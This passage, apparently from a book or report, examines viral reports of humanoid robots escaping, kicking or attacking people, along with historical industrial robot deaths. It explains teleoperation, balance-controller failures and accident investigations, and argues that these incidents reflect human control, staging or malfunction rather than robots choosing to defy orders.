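In an earlier Russian case, the Perm company Promobot announced in June 2016 that one of its wheeled service robots had escaped. According to the company, an engineer had left a gate open at the testing ground, and the robot rolled out into a street, where its battery ran down and it held up traffic. Promobot later said the robot had tried to get out again despite changes to its program, and that the company might have to scrap it.

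Photographs show the robot standing in the road. But even if Promobot's account is entirely true, it hardly describes an escape. The company said it was testing the robot's ability to move around by itself, so a robot that rolled through an open gate was doing what it was set up to do, unless someone had also given it a boundary in a form it could use. Many people at the time suspected a publicity stunt, and the repeat incident did not make the first one more believable.

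In January 2019, just before the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, Promobot said that a Tesla in self-driving mode had hit and "killed" one of its robots. Tesla did not sell a fully self-driving car at the time, and viewers of the company's video noticed what looked like a rope near the robot. Promobot was also exhibiting at the show and stood to benefit from the publicity. This doesn't prove that the collision was staged, but an investigator who had concluded that the 2016 story was probably publicity could reasonably have considered staging more likely from the start in 2019.

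A case from Shanghai is more instructive because the companies involved explained what they had done. A video that circulated in November 2024 shows a small robot called Erbai rolling into a showroom at night and asking the larger robots there whether they are working overtime. One replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites them to come home with it, and a line of robots follows it out. The video looked like security footage, and captions described a kidnapping or a strike.

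Erbai's maker, a company in Hangzhou, said it had obtained permission from the owner of the larger robots to lead them away. It described the event as a test in which its staff had supplied some of the dialogue and simple commands such as "go home". Some of the exchange may therefore have been unscripted, and the robots may have rolled to the door without anybody steering them. But they were not defecting, since both owners had agreed to the plan and the command to leave came from the people running the test. The event was a staged demonstration with some real automation, so a simple yes or no to "was it real?" would be misleading.

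Sometimes the props show that a person arranged the scene. In *A $13,500 Robot Is Begging on Chinese Streets*, Landes describes a G1 kneeling on a pavement in an unnamed Chinese city with sad music playing, a donation bowl in front of it and a request for electricity money on a display on its back. Somebody had to strap on the display, choose the music and put down the bowl, so the plea for money came from a person, though the kneeling could have been either scripted or remotely controlled.

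### How a person moves a robot from another room

People gave Erbai a few commands, whereas in full teleoperation a person controls the robot's movements through a system with several parts.

A person operating a robot remotely uses an input device. A handset usually selects a direction, a speed or a stored movement, whereas a motion-capture suit or a headset with hand controllers measures the operator's movements. Software converts these measurements into targets for the robot, adjusting for differences in arm and leg length. The targets travel to the robot over a cable, Wi-Fi or the mobile network, and a controller there turns them into motor forces. Cameras on the robot send pictures back so that the operator can see what is in front of it.

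A robot's operator can be far away. Annie Lab's *VR-controlled restocking robot video was shot in Japan* (2024) examined a clip of a robot stocking shelves in a Tokyo shop while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it from an office more than 7 km away. People had shared the four-year-old clip with the claim that the shop was in Toronto. The clip showed the operator, but a customer in the shop would have seen only the robot.

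Each part of the chain takes time. Suppose the camera and video compression need 100 milliseconds, the network 30 in each direction, the operator's reaction 250 and the motors 90. The robot then responds

100 + 30 + 250 + 30 + 90 = 500 milliseconds

after an event, or half a second. These are illustrative figures, but they show where the time goes. Distance itself adds almost nothing over a few kilometres, because a signal in optical fibre covers 7 km in about 0.035 milliseconds. An operator who watches from across the room with a handset avoids the camera delay altogether.

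An investigator can measure the delay between a push and the robot's response by counting video frames. At 30 frames per second, half a second is 15 frames. A balance controller can begin to correct a push within a few hundredths of a second, far faster than a person can. A half-second delay is therefore a reason to doubt that the movement was a balance reflex, but it can't distinguish an operator from a language-model planner, which may need a second or longer to produce its next action. Accounts of the delay in Saratov conflict. Mint reports that the robot reacted almost immediately, whereas Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) puts the response a few seconds after the push, which would have given somebody ample time to press a button.

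A humanoid normally keeps its own balance, even when a person is controlling it. Ngo (2025), in *China’s humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral ‘violence test’ video*, describes a G1 in a Shenzhen laboratory that performs kicks under remote control, slips on a carpet, springs back up and then withstands about nine kicks from a demonstrator. O São Gonçalo says that Syoma lost its balance when the customer pushed it and recovered before it attacked him. The recovery was very probably automatic, but that is not evidence of who or what ordered the kick.

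A robot controlled through a motion-capture suit can kick someone by accident. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) covers a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying human movements in real time. The AI-generated entry mentions the risk of AI-driven robots malfunctioning, but in this kind of set-up the robot's leg is supposed to follow a person's leg, so a robot that works correctly can still kick anyone within reach.

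### Optimus and NEO

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is the best-known example of shared control. At a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported that Tesla staff had operated them remotely much of the time, although the robots used AI to walk without outside control. When one guest asked a robot about this on video, it replied that a human was assisting it. The robots' ability to walk autonomously was therefore not evidence that they were conversing without human help.

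The evidence from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 was less direct. A video shows an Optimus robot knocking over some bottles of water on a table, raising both hands to its head as if to take something off, and falling backwards. The robot was wearing nothing on its head, but the gesture would make sense if an operator had pulled off a virtual-reality headset while the software was still copying their hand movements.

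A gesture like taking off a headset is much stronger evidence of an operator than a delay or a clumsy grip, because an autonomous robot would have so little use for it. But a falling robot may throw its arms up, and its hands could end near its head by chance. A learned policy might also reproduce the gesture with nobody connected, if its training recordings came from human operators, as in *Teleopit*, and included the moment when they took off their headsets. An investigator could check this against the log or other films of the same robot.

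The Norwegian-American company 1X has been more open about its use of operators. When it began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said that a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned, with the owner's agreement. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tried the robot before the launch, reported that a person in a headset operated it for the chores she saw. A NEO that drops a plate or walks into a child may therefore be running its own software or following an employee's movements, with no outward difference. The owner's booking for a remote session would be a better clue to who was in control than how the robot behaved.

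### Which signs reveal a hidden operator?

The clearest sign that a person is operating the robot is someone with a handset whose button presses match the robot's movements. The match is essential, because many robots have a minder who holds an emergency stop throughout a demonstration and may never use it. Footage that shows both the person's hands and the robot can help establish whether the presses consistently come before the movements.

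A robot's reaction to something its own sensors could not have detected can also be a sign that a person is operating it. For example, if its cameras face forwards and it turns to greet a child who has walked up silently behind it, someone in the room may be controlling it. The investigator has to know the model well to use this sign, since many robots have sensors that cover every direction.

Human-like hesitation is weak evidence that a person is operating the robot. A robot's hand may approach a cup, stop and try again because its operator can't judge depth through a headset. A learned policy can produce much the same movement when its estimate of the cup's position is uncertain, especially if it was trained on data from human operators. Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of a human operator than it used to be, because language models can now produce it.

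A scripted routine is easier to detect than a human operator because it runs nearly the same way each time. If the shop in Saratov has another film of Syoma fighting, or if Unitree has published the same routine, an investigator can compare the order and timing of the kicks. The movements may still differ by a few centimetres, because the balance software adjusts to the floor and to anyone in the way. A human operator would struggle to reproduce a 20-second sequence so closely, so a match would establish that the robot was playing a stored routine, though not who started it.

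People have some ability to detect a human behind a machine, at least under good conditions. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine in a nonverbal Turing test* (Science Robotics, 2022), Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska had pairs of volunteers work with the child-sized humanoid iCub. One volunteer sat beside the robot and shared a task with it, each pressing a button in response to signals on a screen. Sometimes a program produced iCub's presses, and at other times the robot relayed those of the second volunteer, who was in another room. The volunteer beside the robot had to judge which it was.

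The volunteers recognised human control more often than chance, but could not reliably recognise when the program was in control. The researchers had varied the program's reaction times within the human range, but without following the typical human pattern, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are much slower. Variation of about the right size was apparently enough to make the program pass for a person.

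The task reduced behaviour to the timing of button presses, and volunteers could watch a long series of them from the next seat. The Saratov clip shows a handful of kicks in 20 seconds from a fixed camera, which is far too little to judge the pattern of a robot's timing, though it offers other clues, such as posture and bystanders. The study's results also suggest that a viewer who feels a person must be controlling the robot may be responding to randomness that an engineer added.

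A robot may have an operator even if none is visible. The person may be outside the frame, in the next room or, as in Tokyo, several kilometres away. The operator may not work for the robot's owner either. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that security researchers have shown outsiders can take over some commercial robots. Someone who claims that a robot acted alone should therefore be able to produce its control log, or at least name the people who had access to its controls that day.

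## Why do walking robots hit people when nobody told them to?

A humanoid robot can injure somebody without a hidden operator, a staged scene or any decision to attack. In the best-known clips of 2025 and 2026, the violent movement seems to have had one of two causes. Sometimes the robot's balance software made ever larger corrections because the robot was in a position its training hadn't covered. More often, the robot performed a kick or a dance on command while a person stood within reach.

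### How a balance correction grows into thrashing

The controller at each joint follows the rule introduced earlier, which in words is

torque = stiffness × position error − damping × joint speed

The position error is the gap between the desired and the measured angle. Suppose the stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees) and the damping is 5 newton-metres for each radian per second. A knee at rest 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees, from its target gets a torque of 10 newton-metres, a gentle push. If the target jumps to 1.5 radians away, the commanded torque is 300 newton-metres. Once the knee is moving at 4 radians per second, damping subtracts only 20 newton-metres.

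A large humanoid's motors can deliver that much torque. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives a joint torque of 360 newton-metres for the H1, a Unitree humanoid that stands 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. The control rule drives the limb towards whatever target it receives, so to explain thrashing we have to explain why the targets change erratically.

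On many humanoids, a learned policy sets the joint targets, typically about 50 times a second. Its inputs are usually the tilt and turning speed of the trunk, the angle and speed of each joint, its own previous output, and either a commanded walking speed or the next pose of a dance. During training in simulation, a program rewards the policy for keeping the robot upright, and the feet are nearly always on the ground or about to land. The policy therefore comes to rely on the floor pushing back and straightening the trunk when the ankle presses the toes down.

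A robot hanging from a crane has no floor to push against, so an ankle movement that would normally correct a tilt only moves the foot. The legs carry no weight, so a given torque moves them faster and further than it did in training. The rope also pulls on the head or shoulders and lets the whole body swing. Unless the robot has foot sensors, none of the policy's inputs directly indicates that the feet are in the air. The policy still produces an output, because a neural network does so even for unfamiliar readings.

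A very simple model shows what can follow. Let k be the share of the trunk's tilt that each correction removes, so that

next tilt = (1 − k) × present tilt

On the ground, k might be 0.5, but in the air it may be close to zero because the corrections have almost no effect. It can even be negative. If the body is swinging and each correction comes half a swing late, the correction pushes the body the way it is already going and makes the swing larger.

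| Situation | Start | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground (k = 0.5) | 8° | 4° | 2° | 1° | 0.5° |
| Hanging, corrections have no effect (k = 0) | 8° | 8° | 8° | 8° | 8° |
| Hanging, corrections feed the swing (k = −0.5) | 8° | 12° | 18° | 27° | 40.5° |

The values of k are invented, and a real policy doesn't multiply the tilt by a fixed number. But the last row shows how the same software that steadies a robot on the floor can shake it violently in the air. If the joint targets grow in proportion to the tilt, the position error and the torque from the stiffness term both reach about five times their original values after four corrections. The growth ends when the motors reach their limit, something breaks or somebody cuts the power.

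Hanging up a walking robot is dangerous only if certain software is running while its feet are off the ground. heise's *Malfunction* calls hanging a common procedure, since the frame keeps the robot from tipping over. *China's robot sports craze could eventually put humanoids in homes* (Whiteman and He, 2026) describes an engineer at the Beijing company Booster Robotics using a remote control to make a robot on a ceiling rope jump and land, to test its balance. A sensible precaution is to hold the joints in a soft, fixed pose until the soles touch the floor and only then start the balance policy.

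A robot that has fallen over is in a similar position, because the floor is now against its back. Earlier in 2026 a smaller Unitree humanoid, the G1, fell in front of a crowd in China and thrashed its limbs, bloodying a man's nose, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). A policy trained only to follow a martial-arts routine hasn't learned to lie still after a fall. *A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) proposes a way to train one policy on both fast movements and recovery from falls, which suggests that learning the routine doesn't teach recovery by itself. In a video that IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Video Friday* lists, Unitree says that the G1 has greatly improved stability "under any action sequence" and gets up quickly after a fall, but this is the manufacturer's description of its own demonstration.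 Thrashing also remains a problem in the wider industry. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) mentions erratic thrashing before the August 2026 robot games, although this AI-written entry gives no cause beyond "technical failures".

### The two H1 clips of 2025

In May 2025, people shared a clip of what seems to be an H1 hanging from a stand next to two men. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs, and the stand slips. Nobody was hurt. According to heise, the men dodged the blows, and one of them repositioned the stand and switched the robot off.

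The explanation that spread most widely came from a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs, which noted that the robot was tied to the stand by its head when it was powered on. New Atlas reasons that the robot's sensors may then have registered a fall, and that the flailing was a series of corrections. This fits the mechanism above well, but the channel was interpreting the same few seconds of film as everyone else. New Atlas also allows that the men may have run a program that didn't execute as expected, and heise thinks a coding error is likely. The accounts even disagree about where this happened. According to heise, the test took place in an unidentified Chinese factory, whereas the YouTube channel said it was a public event where Unitree was about to show the robot. Unitree had not replied to New Atlas when the article appeared, and neither outlet had a log or a witness.

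Viewers can't tell from the film whether the tether or a code error caused the flailing, because both would look much the same. If a programmer reversed the sign of one joint reading, for example, the motor would push the joint away from its target, the position error would grow, and the motor would push even harder.

The second clip, from July 2025, has a much better source. It shows an H1 hanging from a crane and swinging until the apparatus crashes down, narrowly missing the technicians. The robot belonged to REK, a company that stages fights between robots piloted by people in VR headsets. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that Cix Liv of REK can be heard asking his colleagues what they had run. He first wrote online that the robot had "completely lost his mind". He later attributed its behaviour to the team running "a full body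 policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", which he advised others not to do.

Liv was there and could find out which program his team had started. He also blamed his own side, which people seldom do without cause. However, nobody has independently verified the clip, and he asked viewers to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs, so some people suspected a publicity stunt. The tether theory had also been circulating for two months, and he could have borrowed it. But even if the team had deliberately hung up the robot and started the policy to make an exciting video, his explanation of the movement would still be correct.

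The July account makes the tether explanation for May more believable because it concerns the same model in the same position, but it can't confirm that explanation, since nobody has established that a balance policy was running in May. An investigator should record the May clip as a probable malfunction with an unknown cause, and the July clip as a malfunction that a team member attributed to a specific mistake. Liv's account would be easy to check. A time-stamped log would show when the policy started and what the joints were doing, and another team could run the same policy on an H1 in a strong frame with everyone well out of reach.

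### Commanded kicks with somebody in the way

The most serious bystander injury described here also has the clearest explanation. On 12 November 2025, a five-year-old girl visited the science museum in Xiangyang, in China's Hubei province, with her kindergarten class. According to her family, a staff member was operating a robot by remote control when it suddenly moved forward and kicked her in the face. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that she lost one tooth on the spot and eventually four in total, and needed three stitches.

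A museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance" and had misoperated the robot. The official had some motive to blame the operator, who worked for a contractor, Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology. But the family also described a person with a remote control, and the Yangcheng Evening News reports much the same explanation from local authorities, who said staff were testing and rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public. The contractor confirmed that the robot was a Unitree and that it had settled with the family. A log could still help establish whether the operator pressed the wrong button or pressed the right one too close to the children. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) adds that the family had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records but had received none.

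In a December 2025 clip, a G1 kicks the man controlling it without anyone having to press a button. Futurism's *Man Operating Robot Accidentally Makes It Kick Him Directly in the Nutsack* describes a man in a motion-capture suit who paces, shadow-boxes and kicks the air in an office while the robot copies him about a second later. The robot then gets in front of him, and its copy of his kick hits him in the groin.

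The person who posted the video on the Chinese site Bilibili said that the man in the suit was directing the robot through a neural-network motion model, and blamed the one-second delay before the robot copied his movements. A man walking at one metre per second is a metre from where he kicked by the time the robot repeats the kick, and may well have walked into its path. The poster thought the delay might fall to 0.1 seconds, which would shrink that distance to 10 cm. Even with no delay, a robot could still kick somebody standing beside it.

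Unitree said that it had supplied only the hardware and that the buyer had developed the combat program, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kick to Man's Vital Area During Sparring*. Both parties were protecting themselves, but their statements are compatible, and the video supports them. Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*, notes that when the man collapsed in pain, the robot adopted his posture too. A robot copying his movements would do this, but an attacker would have no reason to. An AI-written note in the OECD monitor instead attributes the kick to an error in distance measurement, which neither the poster nor Unitree had mentioned.

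There is less evidence about the kick in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China, on 1 June 2026. A humanoid in a blue clown wig, probably a G1, was performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain. His mother said he was not seriously harmed but complained that staff were slow to react. 中国新闻周刊 reports that many children were watching at close range with no solid barrier between them and the robot.

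The robot that kicked a child at a public demonstration appears to have been running its routine as planned with the child within reach, though nobody with access to the robot has said so publicly. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the exact cause of the kick "was not established". The subheading of Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, says engineers thought the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article neither quotes nor names any. Zwiezen (2026), *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*, relies on Futurism, which relied on Shanghai Daily, so the number of English-language articles adds little evidence. The explanation rests on the footage, in which the robot was in the middle of a spinning kick, a standard part of such shows.

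In another accident, in February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset route during a performance at a shopping centre in Chengdu, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person, according to 中国新闻周刊. This accident should be classed separately from those in which a robot carried out its routine correctly, because this robot left its route. A navigation fault, a slip or an operator's mistake could each explain it, and the magazine doesn't give the cause.

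In September 2026 a robot in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, which credits Reuters, says that he dodged a second kick and was unhurt, and that the robot finished with something like a bow or a martial-arts pose, but it gives no cause. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says that it was supposed to mimic human movements but "seemed to have a malfunction". It cites no source for either claim.

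A person steering a robot at close range normally holds the remote control in front of the body, where a kick at chest or waist height could hit it without the robot aiming for it. The clip draws attention because the loss of the remote looks like a bid for freedom. The closing pose suggests that the robot ran a stored routine to its end, as in Saratov, but it may instead have been copying the movements of a person who bowed. Neither explanation requires a malfunction, and the public evidence isn't good enough to choose between them.

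In the Medellín case, the Colombian streamer Westcol was promoting a robot fight. In early October 2026 he was live with the singer Blessd, showing off the humanoid he had bought for a boxing event on 14 November. They put on music so that it could dance. The robot started moving, hit Westcol from behind and knocked him over. Minutes later it broke a pane of glass with another movement. iXBT's *Человекоподобный робот за $100 000 ударил человека, разбил стекло* adds that it then fell and twitched on the floor for a while.

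Infobae's *Robot de Westcol para ‘Stream Fighters 5’ lo golpeó por la espalda* (2026) says flatly that neither a fault nor a decision by the robot caused the blow. It relies on Westcol's account that the robot runs on programmed commands and that people have to train each movement in advance. His account is good evidence of how he normally uses the robot, but it doesn't establish what caused this blow. He had also admitted that he was still learning to handle the robot, and he gains from publicity. An earlier test supports him, however. La Kalle's *Robot humanoide de Westcol al parecer intentó atacar al influencer* describes the robot throwing punches and kicks towards him during a programmed sequence in September, and continuing the sequence after he had moved away. iXBT also suggests poor sensing at close range, but calls this explanation preliminary and doesn't say who proposed it.

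The reports also disagree about the robot's model. iXBT calls it a G1, but Westcol introduced it as a T800, a humanoid from the Shenzhen company EngineAI. El Colombiano's *Westcol compró un robot humanoide de $330 millones* gives its height as almost 1.73 metres, which matches the T800, whereas the G1 is only 1.3 metres tall. The model matters to anyone standing nearby because the G1 weighs 35 kg, while TechNode's *Elon Musk says robot fights are fun* (2026) puts the T800 at 75 kg.

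### How hard is a robot's kick?

The energy of a moving limb is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

where the mass is the part of the limb that takes part in the blow. Nobody has published the figures for these accidents, so they have to come from assumptions. In people, the shin and foot together make up about 6% of body mass, and the table assumes the same for the robots. It treats the whole shin and foot as moving at a single speed, which overstates the energy somewhat because the knee moves more slowly than the toes. It also ignores the thigh, which understates it.

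| Robot | Total mass | Shin and foot (assumed) | Energy at 5 m/s | Energy at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 2.1 kg | 26 joules | 105 joules |
| Unitree H1 | 47 kg | 2.8 kg | 35 joules | 141 joules |
| EngineAI T800 | 75 kg | 4.5 kg | 56 joules | 225 joules |

A 2.7 kg weight dropped from one metre lands with about 26 joules, so even the smallest figure in the table is enough to hurt a child. Because doubling the speed quadruples the energy, a routine that is harmless in slow motion can be dangerous at full speed.

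The assumed speeds are plausible. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) says that the Booster T2, a football-playing humanoid, can kick a ball at over 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second. A stationary ball can leave a foot at no more than twice the foot's speed, even in a perfect collision, so the T2's foot would have to reach at least 14 metres per second. The T2 is a different robot, and the claim may be exaggerated, but it suggests that 10 metres per second is within reach of current machines.

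The injury also depends on how quickly the body stops the foot. The average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance. If a child's stomach gives way by 5 cm, a 26-joule kick exerts

26 ÷ 0.05 = 520 newtons

which is roughly the weight of a 53 kg person. If the foot meets a jaw that gives way by only 1 cm, the force is 2,600 newtons. These are upper estimates, because the child's body also moves backwards and the foot may not stop completely. Still, they suggest why the boy in Urumqi could escape serious harm while the girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth, even if the two kicks were equally hard.

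The motors can also keep pushing after contact. Prada quotes Futurism's figure of more than 100 newton-metres for the G1's joints, which is about 170 newtons at the end of a 60 cm leg. People's Daily's *Chinese humanoid robots enter the global spotlight* gives the T800 a peak torque of 450 newton-metres, or 500 newtons at the end of a 90 cm leg.

The force of a robot's kick isn't evidence of hostility, because the damage a kick does depends on mass, speed and stopping distance, whatever the reason for it. BGR's *Humanoid Robot Showed Off Its Fighting Abilities By Kicking The Company's CEO* reports that EngineAI had a T800 kick the company's chief executive to show off the robot's fighting abilities.

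### Is the robot still acting autonomously?

The word "autonomous" can still be accurate. When the H1 thrashed on its crane in July 2025, its software generated the limb movements, and nobody on the team had asked for them. That was autonomous if the word means that there was no operator. The word is harder to apply to the motion-capture incident, in which the man wearing the suit made the kick himself, or to the one in Xiangyang, where a staff member was holding the remote control.

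Whether a robot attacked or disobeyed someone depends on what information its software had. If a policy's only inputs are tilt, joint readings and the next pose of a dance, it has nothing that represents a person. Given the same readings, it will produce the same kick whether a boy, a cardboard box or empty air is in front of the foot. Contact with the boy changes the joint readings, and the policy may respond to the jolt, but it would respond the same way to a jolt from a box.

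We can test this against the films. The robot in Medellín hit its owner and then broke a pane of glass, as one would expect from a machine that registered neither. In March 2026, a dancing robot in a shopping mall in Shaanxi province hit a child in the face with its arm and went on dancing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). TechNode describes a match between two T800s in which one kicked the other's head off, and the headless robot kept punching without its head-mounted sensors. Its software evidently didn't need them to throw a punch, although a person outside the cage may have been choosing the punches.

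A better objection is that a walking policy does receive one kind of order, the commanded speed. If the H1 on the crane thrashed while its commanded speed was zero, which means "stand still", then an order reached the software that moved the robot, and the robot did something else. Unlike a shouted "stop", that would satisfy the fourth of the five links.

It would still fail the fifth criterion, that the robot's own decision process, and not a fault, selected the contrary act. The policy's outputs would have kept the robot still with its feet on the floor, but in the air they made it thrash. If engineers lower the same robot to the ground and repeat the command, it should stand quietly, whereas a robot set on defying the command would have no reason to stop there. The thrashing is a failure to carry out the order, like a car on ice failing to turn when the driver steers.

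This argument relies on how engineers usually build such policies. Nobody has published the software from any of these accidents, and some humanoids do use cameras to choose their movements. Xinhua reports that many events at the August 2026 games ran without remote controls, to test how well the robots could perceive and decide for themselves. A robot that plays football without remote control has to track the ball, and perhaps other players. If such a robot kicked someone, an investigator couldn't assume that it had no representation of the person, and would need to find out whether the kick depended on where the person was. The simplest test is to repeat the situation with a padded dummy in different positions. A stored routine would sweep through the same space each time, but a kick that followed the dummy would show that the software was using the dummy's position to aim.

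## What do investigations of robot deaths and injuries find?

Industrial robots killed people decades before shops sold humanoids, and courts and safety inspectors have investigated many of the deaths. The findings of these investigations are usually better evidence than a viral video, because an inspector can question witnesses, examine the machine and demand documents. The investigations are also the obvious place to look for older cases of a robot choosing to depart from its program.

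### Williams, Urada and the die-cast operator

Robert Williams worked at a Ford plant in Michigan, where Litton Systems had supplied an automated system for storing parts. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he entered the third level of the storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle, one of the machines that moved the parts, struck him from behind and crushed him. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of warranty and awarded his estate $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting negligence, and tried to recover the money from Ford.

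Litton's claim against Ford may explain why the vehicle could still move. Litton said Ford had agreed to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, but had let Williams in while it was off. Lockout means cutting off and physically locking a machine's energy supply before anyone enters its reach. Neither appeal court decided whether Litton's account was true. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that Litton couldn't recover from Ford in any case, because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses.

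A reported "malfunction" may be in the wider system rather than the robot. The Supreme Court wrote that a "malfunctioning robotic machine" struck Williams, whereas the Court of Appeals wrote that he went in to look at a malfunction in the storage system. A vehicle can make a normal delivery even when the system has lost track of its stock. Neither opinion describes the fault, so they don't establish that the vehicle did anything it wasn't supposed to do.

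Popular accounts differ from the court's version. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, dates the death to 25 January and says that Ford had asked Williams to fetch parts by hand. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* also describes him fetching a part. The court's version is preferable, though it is a short background summary in a dispute about money, written eight years after the death.

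Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki factory in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Posch explains that a safety fence around the robot cut its power when unhooked. Urada climbed over the fence, so the power stayed on. He then started the robot by accident while it was in manual mode, and the arm crushed him. The investigation found that his colleagues didn't know how to use the controls or that opening the fence would have stopped the robot.

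Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reports that the International Labour Organization blamed most robot accidents on human error, citing a 1981 death in a Japanese factory, apparently Urada's. That explanation is partly right for Urada, who bypassed the fence and started the arm himself. But the fence protected only people who opened it, and the organisation also asked designers to build protection into the machines.

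An American accident three years later has a better public record. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the US government's workplace safety research institute, describes a 34-year-old die-cast operator who entered the range of a working robot, presumably to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The course had taught him not to enter the robot's range, according to the CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*.

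According to the same report, the robot stalled when it met the man's body and kept pressing on his chest. The position rule described earlier predicts this behaviour, though a bystander could easily have taken it for determination. A neighbouring worker heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look.

### How many people have robots killed?

The best US count of workplace deaths involving robots is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which reports 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. Because the census has no separate code for robots, he searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot",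 "cobot" and "driverless", read the matches, and kept those that involved a robot.

"Involved" is a broad term here that would cover a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot, or one whom a robot arm knocked into a different machine. The robot was stationary in 34 of the 41 cases and mobile in the other seven. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions include the type of maintenance for 17 of them, of whom 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

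In 32 cases the robot struck the person while moving "under its own power", which means only that its motors were moving it, whoever or whatever had ordered the movement. A headline writer could easily take the phrase to mean that the robots acted on their own.

The figures for maintenance are minimums, because the descriptions are short and often leave out what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 8 of 19 deaths up to 2004 (42%) and 16 of 22 after that (73%). Layne warns that fuller record-keeping may explain this rise. He also believes he missed some deaths, since he didn't search for words such as "manipulator". The census excludes anyone a robot killed outside work, and his data end in 2017, before humanoids were on general sale.

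The death count doesn't measure risk either. The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year. That suggests each robot became less dangerous, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many hours Americans spent near robots.

Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more than the later count, over a shorter period. A looser definition of a robot could explain the difference, so it helps to give the definition when quoting either number.

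There seems to be no newer national count of deaths. The closest alternative covers injuries in one state. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed a week or less of work. One claim led to death benefits.

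Layne found six robot-related deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, while the study of Ohio insurance claims found one death claim. Both counts may be correct, because the studies cover different years and the insurer covers only about two-thirds of the state's workers. Still, someone with only the claims database would get a very different idea of how often robots kill people.

Not all of the 1,076 claims involved a robot hitting someone. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robot parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. The researchers classed only 34 as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, though they couldn't classify another 227.

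Suresh and colleagues also cite a national study, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which found 77 severe injuries between 2015 and 2022 in employers' reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. The study called for more structured and detailed accident descriptions. An investigator who wants to know what made a robot move will often find only a few sentences in the official record.

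### A restart with a man still inside

On 21 September 2026, a robot at the Ottogi SF food factory in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man in his forties, who died in hospital four days later. Seoul Shinmun reported the police account a week after the accident, and another article in the same newspaper, by 이창언 (Lee Chang-eon), gives the company's account. The two accounts agree that a packing robot was idle because of a problem, the man was within its reach, and somebody restarted it believing he had left, but they differ on most of the details.

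| | Police account | Company account |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the accident | About 11:45 | About 11:59 |
| Why the robot was idle | It had stopped working | Workers had stopped it after a problem during a test |
| What the man was doing | Checking under the robot with a colleague | Tidying products on a pallet inside the installation |
| How the restart happened | The colleague came out first, thought the man had followed, and started the robot | Workers moved out, and the restart went ahead without anyone noticing that the man was still inside |

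These differences affect who is to blame. The police version centres on one colleague's mistake, while the company describes a group procedure that failed to account for everybody. The dead man worked for a contractor, so blame also depends on whose job it was to check that he was out. In both versions, a person gave the command to start and the robot carried it out.

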